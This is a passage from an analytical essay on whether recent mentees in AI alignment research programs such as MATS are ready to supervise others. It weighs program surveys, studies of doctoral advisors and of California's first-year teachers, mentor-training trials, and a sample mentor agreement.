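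The two precise cases suggest that a mentee can become a mentor in six months to a year, but both biases suggest that the typical lag is longer. A lag of either two years, as the baseline assumes, or three years is consistent with this evidence.

### Comparison with academic supervision

Academics usually wait much longer before they supervise doctoral students. A doctorate alone commonly takes more than three years, longer than any interval in the table, and most graduates then hold at least one research post before they become a doctoral student's main supervisor.

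A doctoral supervisor is responsible for several years of someone's work and for whether it earns a degree, while a SPAR mentor supervises a three-month, part-time project, which is closer to a doctoral student helping an undergraduate with research. Mentoring at MATS falls between the two, especially if the mentee continues into the extension. Programs also let people mentor at a stage when universities would rarely let them supervise a doctoral student. One of the ten mentors on MATS's 2026 page is still a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins, although he has also spent more than three years as a biosecurity researcher at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organization.

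Counting from the start of a mentorship program also leaves out earlier research experience, so some new mentors look less experienced than they are. Hobbhahn did a doctorate in machine learning before he founded Apollo Research, so his path from first-year doctoral student to mentor took several years more than the table shows. Of the mentees in Winter 2023–24, 28% had a doctorate or were working on one. The previous summer, 13% had a doctorate and another 10% were studying for one, according to Rocket, Gil and colleagues. Such mentees can become mentors after a year and still have trained in research for about as long as an academic. Someone who entered MATS straight from a bachelor's degree and became a mentor a year later would have far less experience than almost any doctoral supervisor.

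## Surveys and interviews: are newly senior researchers ready to supervise?

Career records show that some mentees start supervising within about a year, but not whether they were ready. The published evidence on readiness is mostly opinions that mentees, mentors and employers gave MATS in surveys and interviews. MATS has an interest in the answers, and it rarely reports first-time mentors separately from experienced ones.

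### What mentees thought of their mentors

In MATS's 2024 survey of alumni from its first four programs, 72% of respondents called mentorship the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their fellow mentees. According to MATS, the less valuable mentors generally lacked time or experience. Several of the most valuable mentors were safety researchers at companies that build the largest AI models.

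MATS's description would be accurate whether only a mentor's available time or only their mentoring experience affected how much alumni valued them. To separate the two, MATS would have to compare new mentors who had plenty of time with experienced mentors who had little, and it gives no ratings for either group.

Those groups may also be too small to compare. Suppose a program has 20 mentors: eight who are experienced and have plenty of time, eight who are new and have little time, two who are experienced but busy, and two who are new but available. Mentors with more experience would get better ratings on average, and so would mentors with more time, but only the last four mentors' ratings could help tell whether experience or time made the difference. MATS had 7 mentors in Summer 2022 and 15 in Summer 2023, so the real groups were probably about this small.

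We also don't know whether new mentors tend to have less time. A researcher who takes on a first mentee alongside a demanding job may lack both time and experience. But *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, written by a former mentee, reports a rough impression that the most junior mentors more often wanted collaborators to help develop their research, which would usually mean closer contact. If so, the alumni may have been describing two groups, busy senior mentors and inexperienced junior ones, and both time and experience would matter.

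Ratings from two consecutive cohorts provide another check. In Summer 2023, 5 of 15 mentors were new to MATS, and mentees rated their mentors 8.0 out of 10 on average, according to Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023). The following winter, 16 of 23 mentors were new, and Rocket and colleagues report an average of 8.1. If new mentors had been rated a full point lower than returning ones, their larger share should have lowered the average by about 0.36.

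A very large gap therefore looks unlikely, but this comparison could easily miss a moderate one. Some mentors who were new to MATS, such as Francis Rhys Ward, had already supervised elsewhere. New mentors may also have had fewer mentees each, which would give them less weight in the average. Nanda, a returning mentor, had 10 of that winter's 63 mentees. MATS also replaced optional coaching with research managers that winter, and they may have made up for some of the mentors' inexperience.

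The ratings are hard to interpret. Many mentees have had only one research mentor and cannot tell whether another would have helped them more. Mentees also need their mentors' endorsement to get the extension, and Rocket and colleagues found that this makes some of them reluctant to reveal problems. If they are also reluctant in surveys, the averages are too high for both cohorts.

### What mentors reported about themselves

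Rocket and colleagues asked the Winter 2023–24 mentors how much the program had improved their mentoring ability, compared with not mentoring that winter, and the average answer was 18%. Nobody measured mentoring ability before and after, so the figure mainly shows that mentors believed they had learned something. Judging from other percentages in the survey, about 20 of the 23 mentors seem to have responded.

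The average also combines new and returning mentors. If all 23 had responded and the seven returning mentors had not improved, the 16 new ones would have improved by 26% on average. That would be a lot for ten weeks, and would mean that new mentors started well below the level they could soon reach. If returning mentors improved as much as new ones, one earlier cohort had not been enough to learn the job. Either way, mentors were apparently still learning to supervise while their mentees depended on them.

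One respondent planned to take two or three interns at the Center for Human-Compatible AI the next summer, and said that without MATS they might only have had the confidence to take one or two. They estimated that without the cohort, it would have taken them three to six months longer to supervise the same number of people. This estimate reflects how many people they felt able to supervise, and does not measure how well they supervise. The respondent also thought the mentoring experience had been more important than their mentees' research, though they attributed this partly to unusual circumstances.

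The survey also compared what mentors had hoped to get from the program with what they got. Slightly more mentors gained mentoring experience and helped new researchers than had expected to, but many fewer advanced their own research agenda. Rocket and colleagues believe this shortfall was mainly because first-time mentors expected more progress than ten weeks allowed. They do not give separate figures for first-time mentors, so experienced mentors may have been disappointed too.

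If the organizers are right, many new mentors misjudge how much a beginner can finish. They would make that mistake when choosing and scoping the project, and their mentees would then spend the program trying to catch up with an unrealistic plan. New mentors who count on mentees to advance their research may also be less willing to return. But the cohort's mentors rated their likelihood of recommending MATS to other researchers at 8.2 out of 10 on average, so few can have been very disappointed.

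First-time alignment mentors seem to have published little about how their supervision went. The junior mentor who commented on *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes* was about to start at MATS, so he could only describe how he intended to work. Jérémy Scheurer, who mentored at MATS for the first time in Winter 2023–24, recommended the program as a way for "up-and-coming researchers" to get mentoring experience and make progress on their agendas. MATS published this as a testimonial, a format in which people rarely discuss their mistakes.

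Mentors were more candid when MATS asked them about research managers. One wrote that the research manager had given the mentees' projects some useful structure, "which I didn't quite have the ability or time for". Another heard from the research manager about small problems and signs of dissatisfaction that they would otherwise probably have noticed much later or not at all. A third switched from group to individual meetings after the mentees asked for this through their research manager. MATS doesn't identify these mentors or say how experienced they are, but all three needed help with managing people and projects, and someone can easily become a good researcher without learning to do either.

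MATS also asked mentors whether they could have done the research manager's work themselves, given the extra time. Everyone who responded said they could have provided some of its value, but 57% said they probably would not have spent the time. Mentors may overestimate their management skills, but their answers suggest that more experience alone would not have led most of them to do this work.

### How close mentees are to directing research

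A new mentor usually has to choose or approve a research direction, so a mentee's research taste gives some idea of how soon they could supervise. Halfway through the Winter 2023–24 program, mentors rated their mentees' taste at 7.2 out of 10 on average. Rocket and colleagues had also asked mentees to rate themselves, on a scale that defined several of the scores:

| Score | Research taste |
|---|---|
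| 1 | Needs significant guidance on research direction |
| 3 | Is not often confident about when to stop and change direction |
| 5 | Can tell when they are stuck, but may not find a direction that works |
| 8 | Can typically find and pursue fruitful directions independently |
| 10 | Could lead a research team |

If the mentors used the same definitions, the average mentee was almost able to choose good directions independently but far from able to lead a team. Mentees' ratings of their own taste rose by 1.35 points over the program. If mentors saw the same improvement, at a steady rate, their average rating would have reached about 7.9 by the end.

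This suggests that the typical mentee is almost ready to direct their own project soon after the program. Supervising someone else's project is harder, because the mentor knows less about the work and must also judge what the mentee can manage. SPAR's rule that more junior mentors stay close to their own research partly addresses this, since someone who would score 7 across the field may well score 8 or 9 on the topic they have just spent several months on.

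The ratings may also be too generous. Mentors gave their mentees an average of 7.4 for technical skill, where 5 meant average for a researcher in the domain. MATS had accepted only 15% of applicants, so many mentees could have been better than the average researcher. But mentors had chosen their mentees themselves and may have wanted to think well of them.

The growth model needs only a minority of mentees to become mentors, so the share who score 8 or more would be more useful than the average. An average of 7.2 could come from a cohort where a quarter of mentees scored 9 and the rest 6.6, which would give a program a fair number of possible mentors, or from one where everyone scored close to 7.2, which would give it almost none yet.

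Mentors thought 16% of their mentees could have founded a research organization within a year, which is the closest available figure for how many are ready to supervise. If these mentees became mentors and no others did, the conversion share would fall between the model's break-even point (one in twelve) and its baseline (one in five). But founders also have to raise money and hire staff, so the 16% may leave out some mentees who could supervise a three-month project. It may also include some who would supervise badly. MATS could get a better figure by asking mentors which of their mentees could supervise a project within a year.

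Even then, mentors might find it hard to judge a mentee's research taste. Some people MATS interviewed about hiring in late 2025 said that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who execute well only under close supervision. The ratings for research taste came after about five weeks. A mentee who has made good progress by then may have excellent judgment, or may have a mentor who chose a good problem and corrected the mentee's mistakes.

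These interviews are more recent than the surveys but no more precise. John Teichman conducted all of them and wrote the report. MATS chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field and interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical work. The interviewees mostly discussed whom they would hire, so their comments on independence are only indirect evidence about who can mentor.

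The interviews also suggest that AI tools are raising the standard for juniors. Experienced engineers notice when AI-generated code is poorly designed and correct it, while junior engineers often accept the output uncritically and build things that somebody later has to rewrite. Organizations expected research taste and strategic judgment to become more important as AI systems take over routine work, and described taste as perhaps the hardest skill to cultivate.

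Speed in running experiments is therefore becoming a weaker sign that a new mentor is ready. A mentee with good tools can produce plots and code much faster than before, and the mentor has to decide which to trust. A mentor who accepts AI output uncritically in their own work is unlikely to catch the same mistake in a mentee's. Beginners may also get less practice at judging results if they delegate most of the work that used to teach them how experiments go wrong. The interviewees' forecasts are uncertain, however. When a commenter asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 report on hiring needs had held up, the reply was that MATS had not specifically checked, but that the predictions seemed right in direction.

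### Whether mentors are the limiting factor

When mentors are scarce, programs have a reason to recruit people who are only just ready, rather than waiting as they could if many capable people already wanted to mentor. The interviewees in MATS's late 2025 study mostly described a shortage of mentors, but some large organizations had people with time to supervise and could not grow because internal rules limited hiring.

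MATS has often had more mentoring on offer than it could use. For Winter 2024–25, mentor applicants wanted almost three times as many mentees as MATS expected to accept. One commenter on MATS's account of mentor selection had assumed that senior researchers would be too busy to supervise and found it "wild" that 87 people had applied.

Money had already limited the program a year earlier. For Winter 2023–24, MATS and AI Safety Support, which paid the stipends, cut them from $40 to $30 an hour. Rocket and colleagues estimate that this made room for about 18 more mentees in a cohort of 63. When MATS asked mentors about taking on one more mentee, only 20% said they would have spent less time on their other mentees, although almost all would have had less time for their own research. MATS could probably have given many mentors another mentee without much effect on the existing ones.

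A more recent count is harder to interpret. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for Summer 2026, and 804 reached the stage at which individual streams review applicants. The streams ranked 189 people they were interested in supervising. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* explains that cohort size limits the number of offers but not the number of people streams rank.

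The figures show that the streams found more acceptable applicants than MATS had places for, even after leaving out three quarters of the people they could have ranked. With more money, MATS could probably have filled some additional places without lowering its standards. We can't tell from the count how many, because mentors may not have had room for all 63. A stream with one place might rank three people in case its first choice declined.

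Other programs appear to have the opposite problem. A spring 2026 review of hiring and training in AI safety found that many research fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, despite acceptance rates often below 3%. The reviewer based this on their own research, then unpublished. The review also concluded that senior researchers who can mentor are scarce, but that conclusion relied heavily on reports by MATS and its co-director, so it doesn't independently confirm the interviews.

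*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, describes many more applicants than programs can accept. Programs that still have empty places must therefore have decided that the remaining applicants were not good enough, or not a good enough match for the mentors they had. In Summer 2023, for example, one MATS mentor took no mentees because no applicant met their standards. Because a poor match is also a possible reason, empty places alone do not show that a program has enough mentors.

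But those standards partly depend on how much time mentors have. Rocket and colleagues reported in 2023 that mentors often had only one or two hours a week to discuss the technical side of a project. A mentor with two hours a week can't take someone who needs five. MATS said at the time that it would rather reject a strong participant than admit a weak one, because it considered mentor time the limiting constraint. Programs can therefore have empty places and still be short of supervision. More mentors would help fill those places only if they had the time and skill to supervise people current mentors turn down.

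The empty places could also have more ordinary explanations. Selection is unreliable, so programs may reject people who would have done well. Some may count beds and desks as capacity without having enough mentors for that many people. To find out how much the supply of mentors matters, programs would have to publish how many mentees each mentor was willing to take, how many each accepted, and why the remaining places stayed empty.

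The limiting factor probably differs between programs. An in-person program has to pay for housing, offices and stipends, so it may run out of money before it runs out of mentors. An online program has few of these costs. A former participant in AI Safety Camp, a part-time online program, commented on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that mentoring capacity was the camp's only bottleneck. In-person programs can also find mentors quickly when they expand. A commenter on a forum post about fellowships with very low acceptance rates said that Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and guessed that capacity across AI safety programs had grown about as fast as interest over the previous two years.

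More people therefore seem willing to mentor than employers suggest, but nobody has shown how well the additional people would supervise. MATS's count of mentor applicants includes people it rejected without trying them out with mentees. Employers may also have a more demanding kind of supervision in mind. An organization that hires a junior researcher needs someone to supervise them for years, while a program needs someone for a few months and can provide a research manager to help.

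The number of mentor places needed also suggests that programs already depend on fairly new supervisors. The spring 2026 review projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year. Supervising them would take 500 to 625 mentor places at four mentees per mentor, roughly SPAR's ratio of mentees to projects, or around 1,700 to 2,100 at MATS's Summer 2026 ratio. In early 2024, Rocket and colleagues estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers. The field has grown since then, and some people mentor in several programs a year, but it seems unlikely that programs could fill that many places with experienced supervisors alone.

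## Observational studies: do trainees of less experienced supervisors do worse?

No large study seems to have tested whether alignment mentees do worse under new mentors. MATS's alumni survey could not separate the effects of mentors' inexperience from those of their lack of time. Universities and schools have much longer records, which researchers have used to compare hundreds of thousands of trainees. The largest university studies find that students of newer supervisors do at least as well as other students, while a study of Californian schools finds that pupils of first-year teachers learn less.

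Nobody assigned the trainees in these studies to supervisors at random. Some of the differences may therefore reflect who chose whom.

### Mathematicians and the students of their students

In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) measured a mathematician's success by the number of students he or she later trained, which they call fecundity. This measure suits the question of how a mentor pool grows because it counts how many people former students go on to supervise. It is also correlated with more familiar signs of success. Mathematicians who trained more students published more, and members of the US National Academy of Sciences trained far more students than non-members.

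Malmgren and colleagues used data from the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whom. They studied the 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960, whose records were the most reliable. Wars and changes in research funding affected how many of these mathematicians had the chance to train students, so a raw comparison between a supervisor's early and late students would have been misleading. To account for this, the researchers generated 1,000 random versions of the family tree in which students who had graduated in the same year swapped supervisors. The average over these trees gives the number of students each group would be expected to train, so each group is compared with people who entered the same job market.

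When a supervisor trained ten or more students, the first third to graduate went on to train 29% more students than expected, and the last third trained 31% fewer. In the growth model, raising the conversion share by 29% would speed up growth slightly more than halving the lag would.

However, a program that recruits a first-time mentor can't know whether that person will eventually train ten students. The students of supervisors who trained only one or two people are more informative here, since those supervisors had at most one earlier student to learn from. These students trained 37% more people than expected.

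One possible explanation from Malmgren and colleagues is that supervisors give each student more attention when they have few students or are early in their careers. Another is that students who want to build a research group seek out rising supervisors, while less ambitious students prefer established ones. If attention is the reason, alignment programs could get a similar benefit by giving new mentors few mentees and enough time, but if students' choices are the reason, having a new mentor gives mentees no advantage. The researchers also doubted whether the pattern would hold outside mathematics, a field in which many people believe the best work comes early in life.

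### Doctoral supervisors in France and the United States

Early-career supervisors are usually relatively new to both research and supervising. Corsini, Pezzoni and Visentin (2022), in *What makes a productive Ph.D. student?*, measured the two separately for the supervisors of 77,143 people who completed doctorates in science, engineering or mathematics in France between 2000 and 2014. They defined seniority as the years since the supervisor's first publication, and mentoring experience as the number of the supervisor's students who had successfully defended a thesis before the new student started. The two measures are only weakly correlated, so the data include senior researchers with no former students and younger ones with several.

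Students of experienced supervisors published fewer papers, although the researchers had expected them to publish more. Students whose supervisors had more than seven former students published 0.55 fewer papers than students whose supervisors had none, or 23% of the average student's 2.37. Students of highly experienced supervisors also received fewer citations for their papers. These comparisons account for the supervisor's own publications, the number of other students in the group, the department and the field. Corsini and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that supervisors give more support to their first students.

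Their "no experience" group, which supervised 42% of the students, included some supervisors who weren't beginners. Supervisors stayed in the group until one of their students had defended, so someone who had supervised a first student for two years would still count as inexperienced when the next one arrived.

Students published most when their supervisor was about ten years past a first paper, and less when the supervisor was more junior or more senior. The difference for junior supervisors looks small. According to the regression coefficients, students of a supervisor three years past a first paper would publish about 0.09 fewer papers than students of one at the peak, or 4% of the average. But the average supervisor was 11.5 years past a first paper, so the estimate for very junior supervisors comes mostly from a curve fitted to people with much longer careers.

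The supervisor's research record mattered more. An additional 14 papers by the supervisor (one standard deviation) in the five years before the student started was associated with 0.39 more papers by the student.

Students can also publish many papers without being well trained. When Corsini and colleagues counted only papers similar to the student's thesis, the pattern reversed, and students of mid-career supervisors published the least. The researchers suggest that supervisors who want a promotion may use students as labor on unrelated projects. An alignment mentor who mainly wants help with their own agenda could similarly leave a mentee with several papers but little practice in choosing research questions.

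The largest study, *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026), covers 250,838 pairs of advisors and doctoral students at 312 US universities. Students of early-career advisors published more, were cited more and were more likely to get a faculty job at a US institution within five years. Their odds of getting such a job were about 16% higher than for students of mid-career advisors and 28% higher than for students of late-career advisors.

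The difference in publications was modest. Students of late-career advisors scored 0.06 lower during the doctorate on a scale that adjusts for field and year. Such scales usually set the average at 1, which would make the gap about 6%. The gap grew when Hong and colleagues adjusted for how much the advisors themselves published, so younger advisors' own productivity doesn't explain it.

The gap after graduation was also wider among students who published more, rising from 0.028 at the 20th percentile of student productivity to 0.083 at the 80th. Alignment programs are highly selective, so the figure for more productive students may be more relevant to them. Strong students may benefit more from working closely with an advisor, but they may also be better at spotting young advisors who are about to do well.

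Older advisors had advantages that don't show up in paper counts. In mathematics and computing, the odds that a student later worked with one of the advisor's collaborators, without the advisor, were 24% higher for students of late-career advisors than for students of early-career advisors. Among graduates in these subjects who got faculty jobs, students of mid-career advisors were more likely to get one at a university ranked in the top 11–20%. A new alignment mentor probably also has fewer people to introduce a mentee to, and this could affect the mentee's next job more than the project does.

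### Evidence in favor of experienced supervisors

Some smaller or less detailed studies, however, suggest that trainees of less experienced supervisors do worse. *Do successful PhD outcomes reflect the research environment rather than academic ability?* (Belavy, Owen and colleagues, 2020) followed 198 doctoral students in the health faculty of an Australian university. A panel had scored each supervisory team on its track record, its grants, and how many earlier students had finished and published. Students whose team received the maximum score published 3.4 papers on average, and the others published 1.8.

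This score mixes experience with success. A supervisor whose ten former students published nothing would be experienced but score poorly, so the result may only mean that supervisors whose past students published more tend to have later students who do too. Academic rank is a more direct measure of seniority. Students of full professors averaged 3.9 papers, compared with 2.4 for students of lecturers and senior lecturers, but with so few students this difference could easily be due to chance.

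*Understanding the Advisor-advisee Relationship via Scholarly Data Analysis* (2020) reports that students achieved most when their advisor had an academic age of 10 to 27 years. The lower end of this range is close to the peak in the French data. The paper attributes the weaker results of students with younger advisors to the advisors' limited capacity and resources, but notes that the relationship is only a correlation.

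The only evidence on the case most like a recent alignment mentee who starts mentoring is an opinion. In interviews for *Factors influencing the utilization of doctoral research findings at a university*, an academic leader in South Africa said that some supervisors had "just finished their PhD" and that quality suffered. Others complained that there were too few qualified supervisors for the number of students and that supervisors felt pressure to take on many students, so overload could explain some of the problem.

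These findings are compatible if research experience and supervising experience have different effects. Students seem to lose little when an established researcher supervises for the first time. They seem to do worse mainly when their supervisor is in the first decade of research or has published little. Many new alignment mentors are new to supervising and fairly new to research.

### California's sudden need for teachers

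California's schools added many inexperienced teachers at once after 1996, a situation the doctoral studies don't cover. That year the state began paying schools to cut kindergarten through third-grade classes from about 30 pupils to 20. The policy cost more than a billion dollars a year and created 25,000 teaching posts in its first two years. Schools filled many of them with people who had never taught before or were not fully certified.

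In *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, Jepsen and Rivkin (2009) separated the benefit of smaller classes from the harm of having newer teachers. They compared test scores across grades and years within the same school. A new principal or a local recession would affect every grade, so it would not distort the comparison. They could then see whether, for instance, third grade did worse relative to the school's other grades in a year when more third-grade teachers were new.

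Reducing a class by ten pupils raised mathematics scores by about 0.10 standard deviations and reading scores by 0.06. Having a first-year teacher instead of one with at least two years of experience lowered them by 0.10 and 0.07, respectively. A pupil who moved from a class of 30 with an experienced teacher to a class of 20 with a first-year teacher therefore gained almost nothing. But most pupils in the affected grades got a smaller class, and only about 12% of teachers in grades two to four were in their first year in 1997–98.

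Jepsen and Rivkin combined these estimates with the actual changes in California's schools. For mathematics, they calculated the following effects in standard deviations:

| Source of change | 1995 to 1997 | 1995 to 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller classes | +0.126 | +0.172 |
| Less experienced teachers | −0.007 | −0.001 |
| Fewer fully certified teachers | −0.003 | −0.003 |
| Total | +0.116 | +0.167 |

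Inexperience initially cancelled about 6% of the gain from smaller classes, but later almost none of it, partly because teachers improved quickly. In mathematics, the penalty for a second-year teacher was only about a fifth of that for a first-year teacher. Hiring also slowed, and the share of first-year teachers fell to about 6% by 2001.

Another worry was that schools had lowered their standards to fill so many posts, which would have left them with weaker teachers for decades. Jepsen and Rivkin found no sign that teachers from larger hiring cohorts were less effective, although the biggest wave of hiring came before their test data began.

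The harm was uneven. Many experienced teachers in poor parts of Los Angeles left for new posts in richer areas. Between 1995 and 1997, the estimated net gain in mathematics was 0.131 in schools with few poor pupils and 0.099 in those where most pupils were poor and most were Black or Hispanic. By 2001, the gap had nearly closed. The best-funded alignment programs could similarly draw experienced mentors away from smaller ones.

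MATS has made a similar trade by adding mentors much faster than mentees, so mentors had an average of 1.5 fewer mentees each in Summer 2026 than in Winter 2023–24. In the French data, each additional student under the same supervisor was associated with 0.12 fewer papers per student. A reduction of 1.5 students would correspond to about 0.18 more papers per student, or 8% of the average. These figures come from doctorates and are weak evidence about three-month projects, but they suggest that smaller groups could make up for some loss of experience.

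California also benefited because its hiring surge ended, whereas a program that keeps growing quickly will always have many new mentors. If MATS kept growing at its average rate of 34% per cohort and 10% of mentors left each time, 55% of mentors would be in their first year, compared with 19% in a pool of constant size. If new mentors were as far behind experienced ones as first-year teachers were in mathematics, this difference would lower the average by 0.036 standard deviations. That is five times the initial loss from inexperience in California, but only about a third of the gain from ten fewer pupils. The actual loss is probably smaller, because not every mentor new to MATS is a beginner.

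### How far the results apply to alignment mentors

An early-career professor has usually completed a doctorate and beaten many other candidates to a job. To supervise doctoral students in France, a professor also needs a habilitation, which depends mainly on research achievements. So many people who would have supervised badly because they were weak researchers never appear in the data. Corsini and colleagues recommend encouraging first-time supervisors, but only those who already meet the requirements, and suggest raising the publication standard for the habilitation.

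Alignment programs also select their mentors, but often on a much shorter track record. New mentors who already have a doctorate may be comparable to young academics, but those with only a bachelor's degree and a year in the field fall outside the range these studies cover well. The results therefore support letting capable researchers supervise early, but not assuming that every successful mentee is ready to do so.

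A doctorate also lasts long enough that even a supervisor's first student gets much of their supervision from someone with a year or two of practice, but an alignment mentee can spend the whole program with a mentor in their first 12 weeks of supervising. In this respect, the first-year teachers in California may be a better comparison, and they did clearly worse than colleagues with at least two years of experience.

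Selection is also less of a problem in the school study, because pupils have little control over which teacher they get, whereas doctoral students can read a supervisor's papers and talk to the group before they apply. Corsini and colleagues argue that selection causes little bias, partly because supervisors find it hard to judge ability at the start of a doctorate. But students can still judge supervisors. Their additional check used participation in school mathematics contests, which identifies only some of the most able students. So new doctoral supervisors could show no penalty partly because good students chose promising supervisors.

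On the other hand, inexperience may harm the results of first-year teachers' students more than those of new alignment mentors' mentees. Teaching a class for the first time is harder in some ways than mentoring one or two adults on a familiar topic. New teachers have to learn to keep order and plan lessons while they learn to explain the material. A new mentor can also leave some of the planning to a research manager.

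Alignment is a young field, which could favor recent mentees as supervisors. A professor who has supervised 20 doctoral students may never have run the kind of experiment a current project needs, while last year's mentee may have spent months debugging one. According to Hong and colleagues, research on doctoral supervision also suggests that early-career advisors are more directly involved in their students' projects.

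The US data show no sign that early-career advisors have their greatest advantage in fields where methods change quickly, which we would expect if recent hands-on skill were the main reason for their success. Their advantage over late-career advisors in trainees' odds of a faculty job was largest in medicine and health, at 41%, and smallest in mathematics and computing, at 16%. Combining computing with mathematics may hide a larger effect in computing, because mathematical methods stay useful for longer. In France, mentoring experience had no measurable relationship with the number of papers that mathematics students published. The argument from recent experience is still plausible for alignment, but these studies give it little support.

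MATS could estimate the effect of experience from its own records by comparing the same mentor's first, second and third cohorts, which would control for lasting differences between mentors, such as research ability. It could score mentees using the double-blind reviews for the extension, which don't rely on mentors judging their own mentees. MATS would also need to compare each mentor with others in the same cohort, since mentees may have become stronger or weaker over time. If scores rose sharply between a mentor's first and second cohorts, new mentors would need most of their help in the first few months.

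## Controlled trials of mentor training

If new mentors need most of their help in the first few months, a program could provide some of it as a course. Universities have run such courses for about twenty years. One of the best studied is *Entering Mentoring*, which began at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Mentors who take it tend to report becoming more skilled and changing some of their habits. Their mentees notice some of these changes, but the trials did not measure whether the mentees did better research.

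### A trial at 16 medical centers

In *Training Mentors of Clinical and Translational Research Scholars*, Pfund and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 283 mentors at 16 academic health centers in the United States and Puerto Rico to either an eight-hour mentor training course (144 mentors) or a control group (139 mentors). Each mentor took part with one mentee, who spent at least half their time on clinical or translational research (testing treatments in patients, or turning laboratory findings into medical practice). Six of the centers already had formal mentor training, and about a fifth of the mentors in each group had taken some before the trial.

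Most centers taught the course as four two-hour sessions. It took five weeks on average, and 111 of the 144 mentors completed all eight hours. The researchers interviewed mentors and mentees before the course and three months after it, when the trial ended.

The main outcome was the mentors' ratings of themselves on the Mentoring Competency Assessment, which lists 26 skills, each scored from 1 (not at all skilled) to 7 (extremely skilled). The average rose by 0.40 points among trained mentors and by 0.18 in the control group. The difference of 0.22 is equivalent to each trained mentor gaining one extra point on about six of the 26 skills. It is unlikely to be due to chance, but the mentors knew whether they had taken the course, and those who had just spent eight hours on it had a reason to believe it worked.

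The mentees are better judges of the course, because 93% of them did not know which group their mentor was in. They rated their mentors before and after the course, and the change in ratings did not differ significantly between the groups (P = 0.20). A trial with about 140 mentees in each group will often miss a difference smaller than a third of a standard deviation, so this does not rule out a modest effect.

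At the final interview, the researchers also asked everyone to re-rate the mentor's earlier skills from memory. Compared with these remembered starting points, mentees of trained mentors reported a gain of 0.35 and mentees of control mentors a gain of 0.16, a significant difference. The trained mentors' own gain grew to 0.70, compared with 0.20 for the control group, because the trained mentors now rated their starting skills about 0.3 points lower.

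Ratings from memory can show an improvement that a direct before-and-after comparison would hide. A mentor who has never thought about how to check a mentee's understanding might give herself a 6 before the course, then learn during it that she deserved a 4. But people may also remember an improvement just because they noticed a change. If a mentor proposes a written agreement, the mentee may conclude that the mentor has improved, whether or not the supervision has. The paper's abstract includes only the remembered ratings from mentees, so anyone who reads no further will miss the direct comparison.

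The researchers also asked about specific changes in behavior. Among mentors, 87% of the trained group had made at least one change, compared with 42% of the control group. Among mentees, 68% of those with trained mentors noticed at least one improvement, compared with 57% of the others, and 44% noticed two or more, compared with 24%. The control group's mentors had taken no course, so the improvements their mentees noticed may have come from the pairs getting to know each other better, or from the first interview making the mentors think about their mentoring. MATS mentors estimated that one winter of mentoring had improved their ability by 18%, but there was no control group to compare them with.

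### What the course teaches

The course grew out of a seminar for graduate students and postdocs who supervised undergraduates in the lab. *Entering Mentoring* (Handelsman, Pfund and colleagues, 2005) divided it into eight one-hour sessions. The version in the trial, University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Clinical and Translational Research Mentor Training Curriculum* (2012), covers six topics. For each topic, the table gives the average gain with trained mentors and then with control mentors. "Unclear" means the two groups did not differ significantly.

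| Topic | Example of what mentors practice | Mentors' direct ratings | Mentees' ratings from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Giving constructive feedback | +0.53, +0.23 | Unclear |
| Expectations | Agreeing on what each side will do | +0.45, +0.14 | +0.48, +0.21 |
| Understanding | Finding out what a mentee has not understood, and why | Unclear | +0.37, +0.16 |
| Equity and inclusion | Noticing their own assumptions about a mentee | Unclear | +0.21, +0.07 |
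| Independence | Building a mentee's confidence | Unclear | +0.33, +0.15 |
| Professional development | Talking regularly about career goals | +0.37, +0.16 | +0.33, +0.18 |

Trained mentors thought they had improved most at communication, but that was the only topic on which their mentees did not report a significantly larger gain, even when rating the change from memory. The evidence is strongest for the topic of expectations, where the difference between the groups is largest in both columns. The researchers did not adjust for testing so many outcomes, so the results for single topics are less certain than the overall ones.

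In each session, mentors discuss case studies and problems with their own mentees. A facilitator keeps the discussion going but doesn't have to be an expert on mentoring. Handelsman and colleagues had the impression that people who had never run a research group led the seminar as well as experienced professors did. If they are right, a research manager could lead it in an alignment program. They recommend holding the first session before the mentees start work. In their experience, the seminar works best alongside a full-time summer program, because mentors have to solve problems quickly and can try out ideas soon after discussing them. MATS runs in much the same way.

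### Writing an agreement with a first mentee

Wisconsin's Center for the Improvement of Mentored Experiences in Research (CIMER) distributes a 15-minute exercise on written agreements in *Aligning expectations between mentor and mentee*. Mentors read sample agreements, mark the items they would want in their own, and compare their choices in pairs. In one sample that accompanies the curriculum, *Mentor-Mentee Contract* (2012), McMahon tells her graduate students that her job includes starting new research and that they will help her carry it out. An alignment mentor who hopes a mentee will advance the mentor's own research agenda could say so just as openly.

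The mentor then writes an agreement with the mentee. In the versions from the UAB Center for Clinical and Translational Science (2023) in Alabama and in the University of Georgia's *Mentor-Mentee Compact*, both people write their answers separately, then meet to agree on a joint version and sign it. Answering separately is useful because a mentee who has seen the mentor's answers may just agree with them. In the Alabama version, the mentee writes out the agreed answers, keeps the document and updates it when necessary.

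Suppose that someone who was an alignment mentee last year now supervises a first mentee for 12 weeks. The project is to train a probe, a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activity, to detect when the model's answers are false. Their agreement might develop like this:

| Question | Mentor's answer | Mentee's answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do we meet? | An hour every Monday | Twice a week, plus quick help with bugs | An hour on Mondays, 20 minutes on Thursdays, and replies to messages within one working day |
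| Who will be an author? | Mentee first, mentor last | Mentee first, and a friend who may help with the code | Mentee first if they run most of the experiments and write the first draft. We discuss anyone else before they start work |
| When do we abandon the project? | If nothing looks promising halfway through | When the program ends | In week 4, we compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text of the answer. If the probe isn't at least five percentage points more accurate, we switch to our backup project |

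Without this exercise, the mentee might have spent the first weeks wondering why the mentor was so hard to reach. The last row is probably the most valuable. "Nothing looks promising" leaves the decision until both have put six weeks into the project and want to see promise in it. A date and a test also make it easier for the mentee to report a bad result, because they have already agreed on what happens next.

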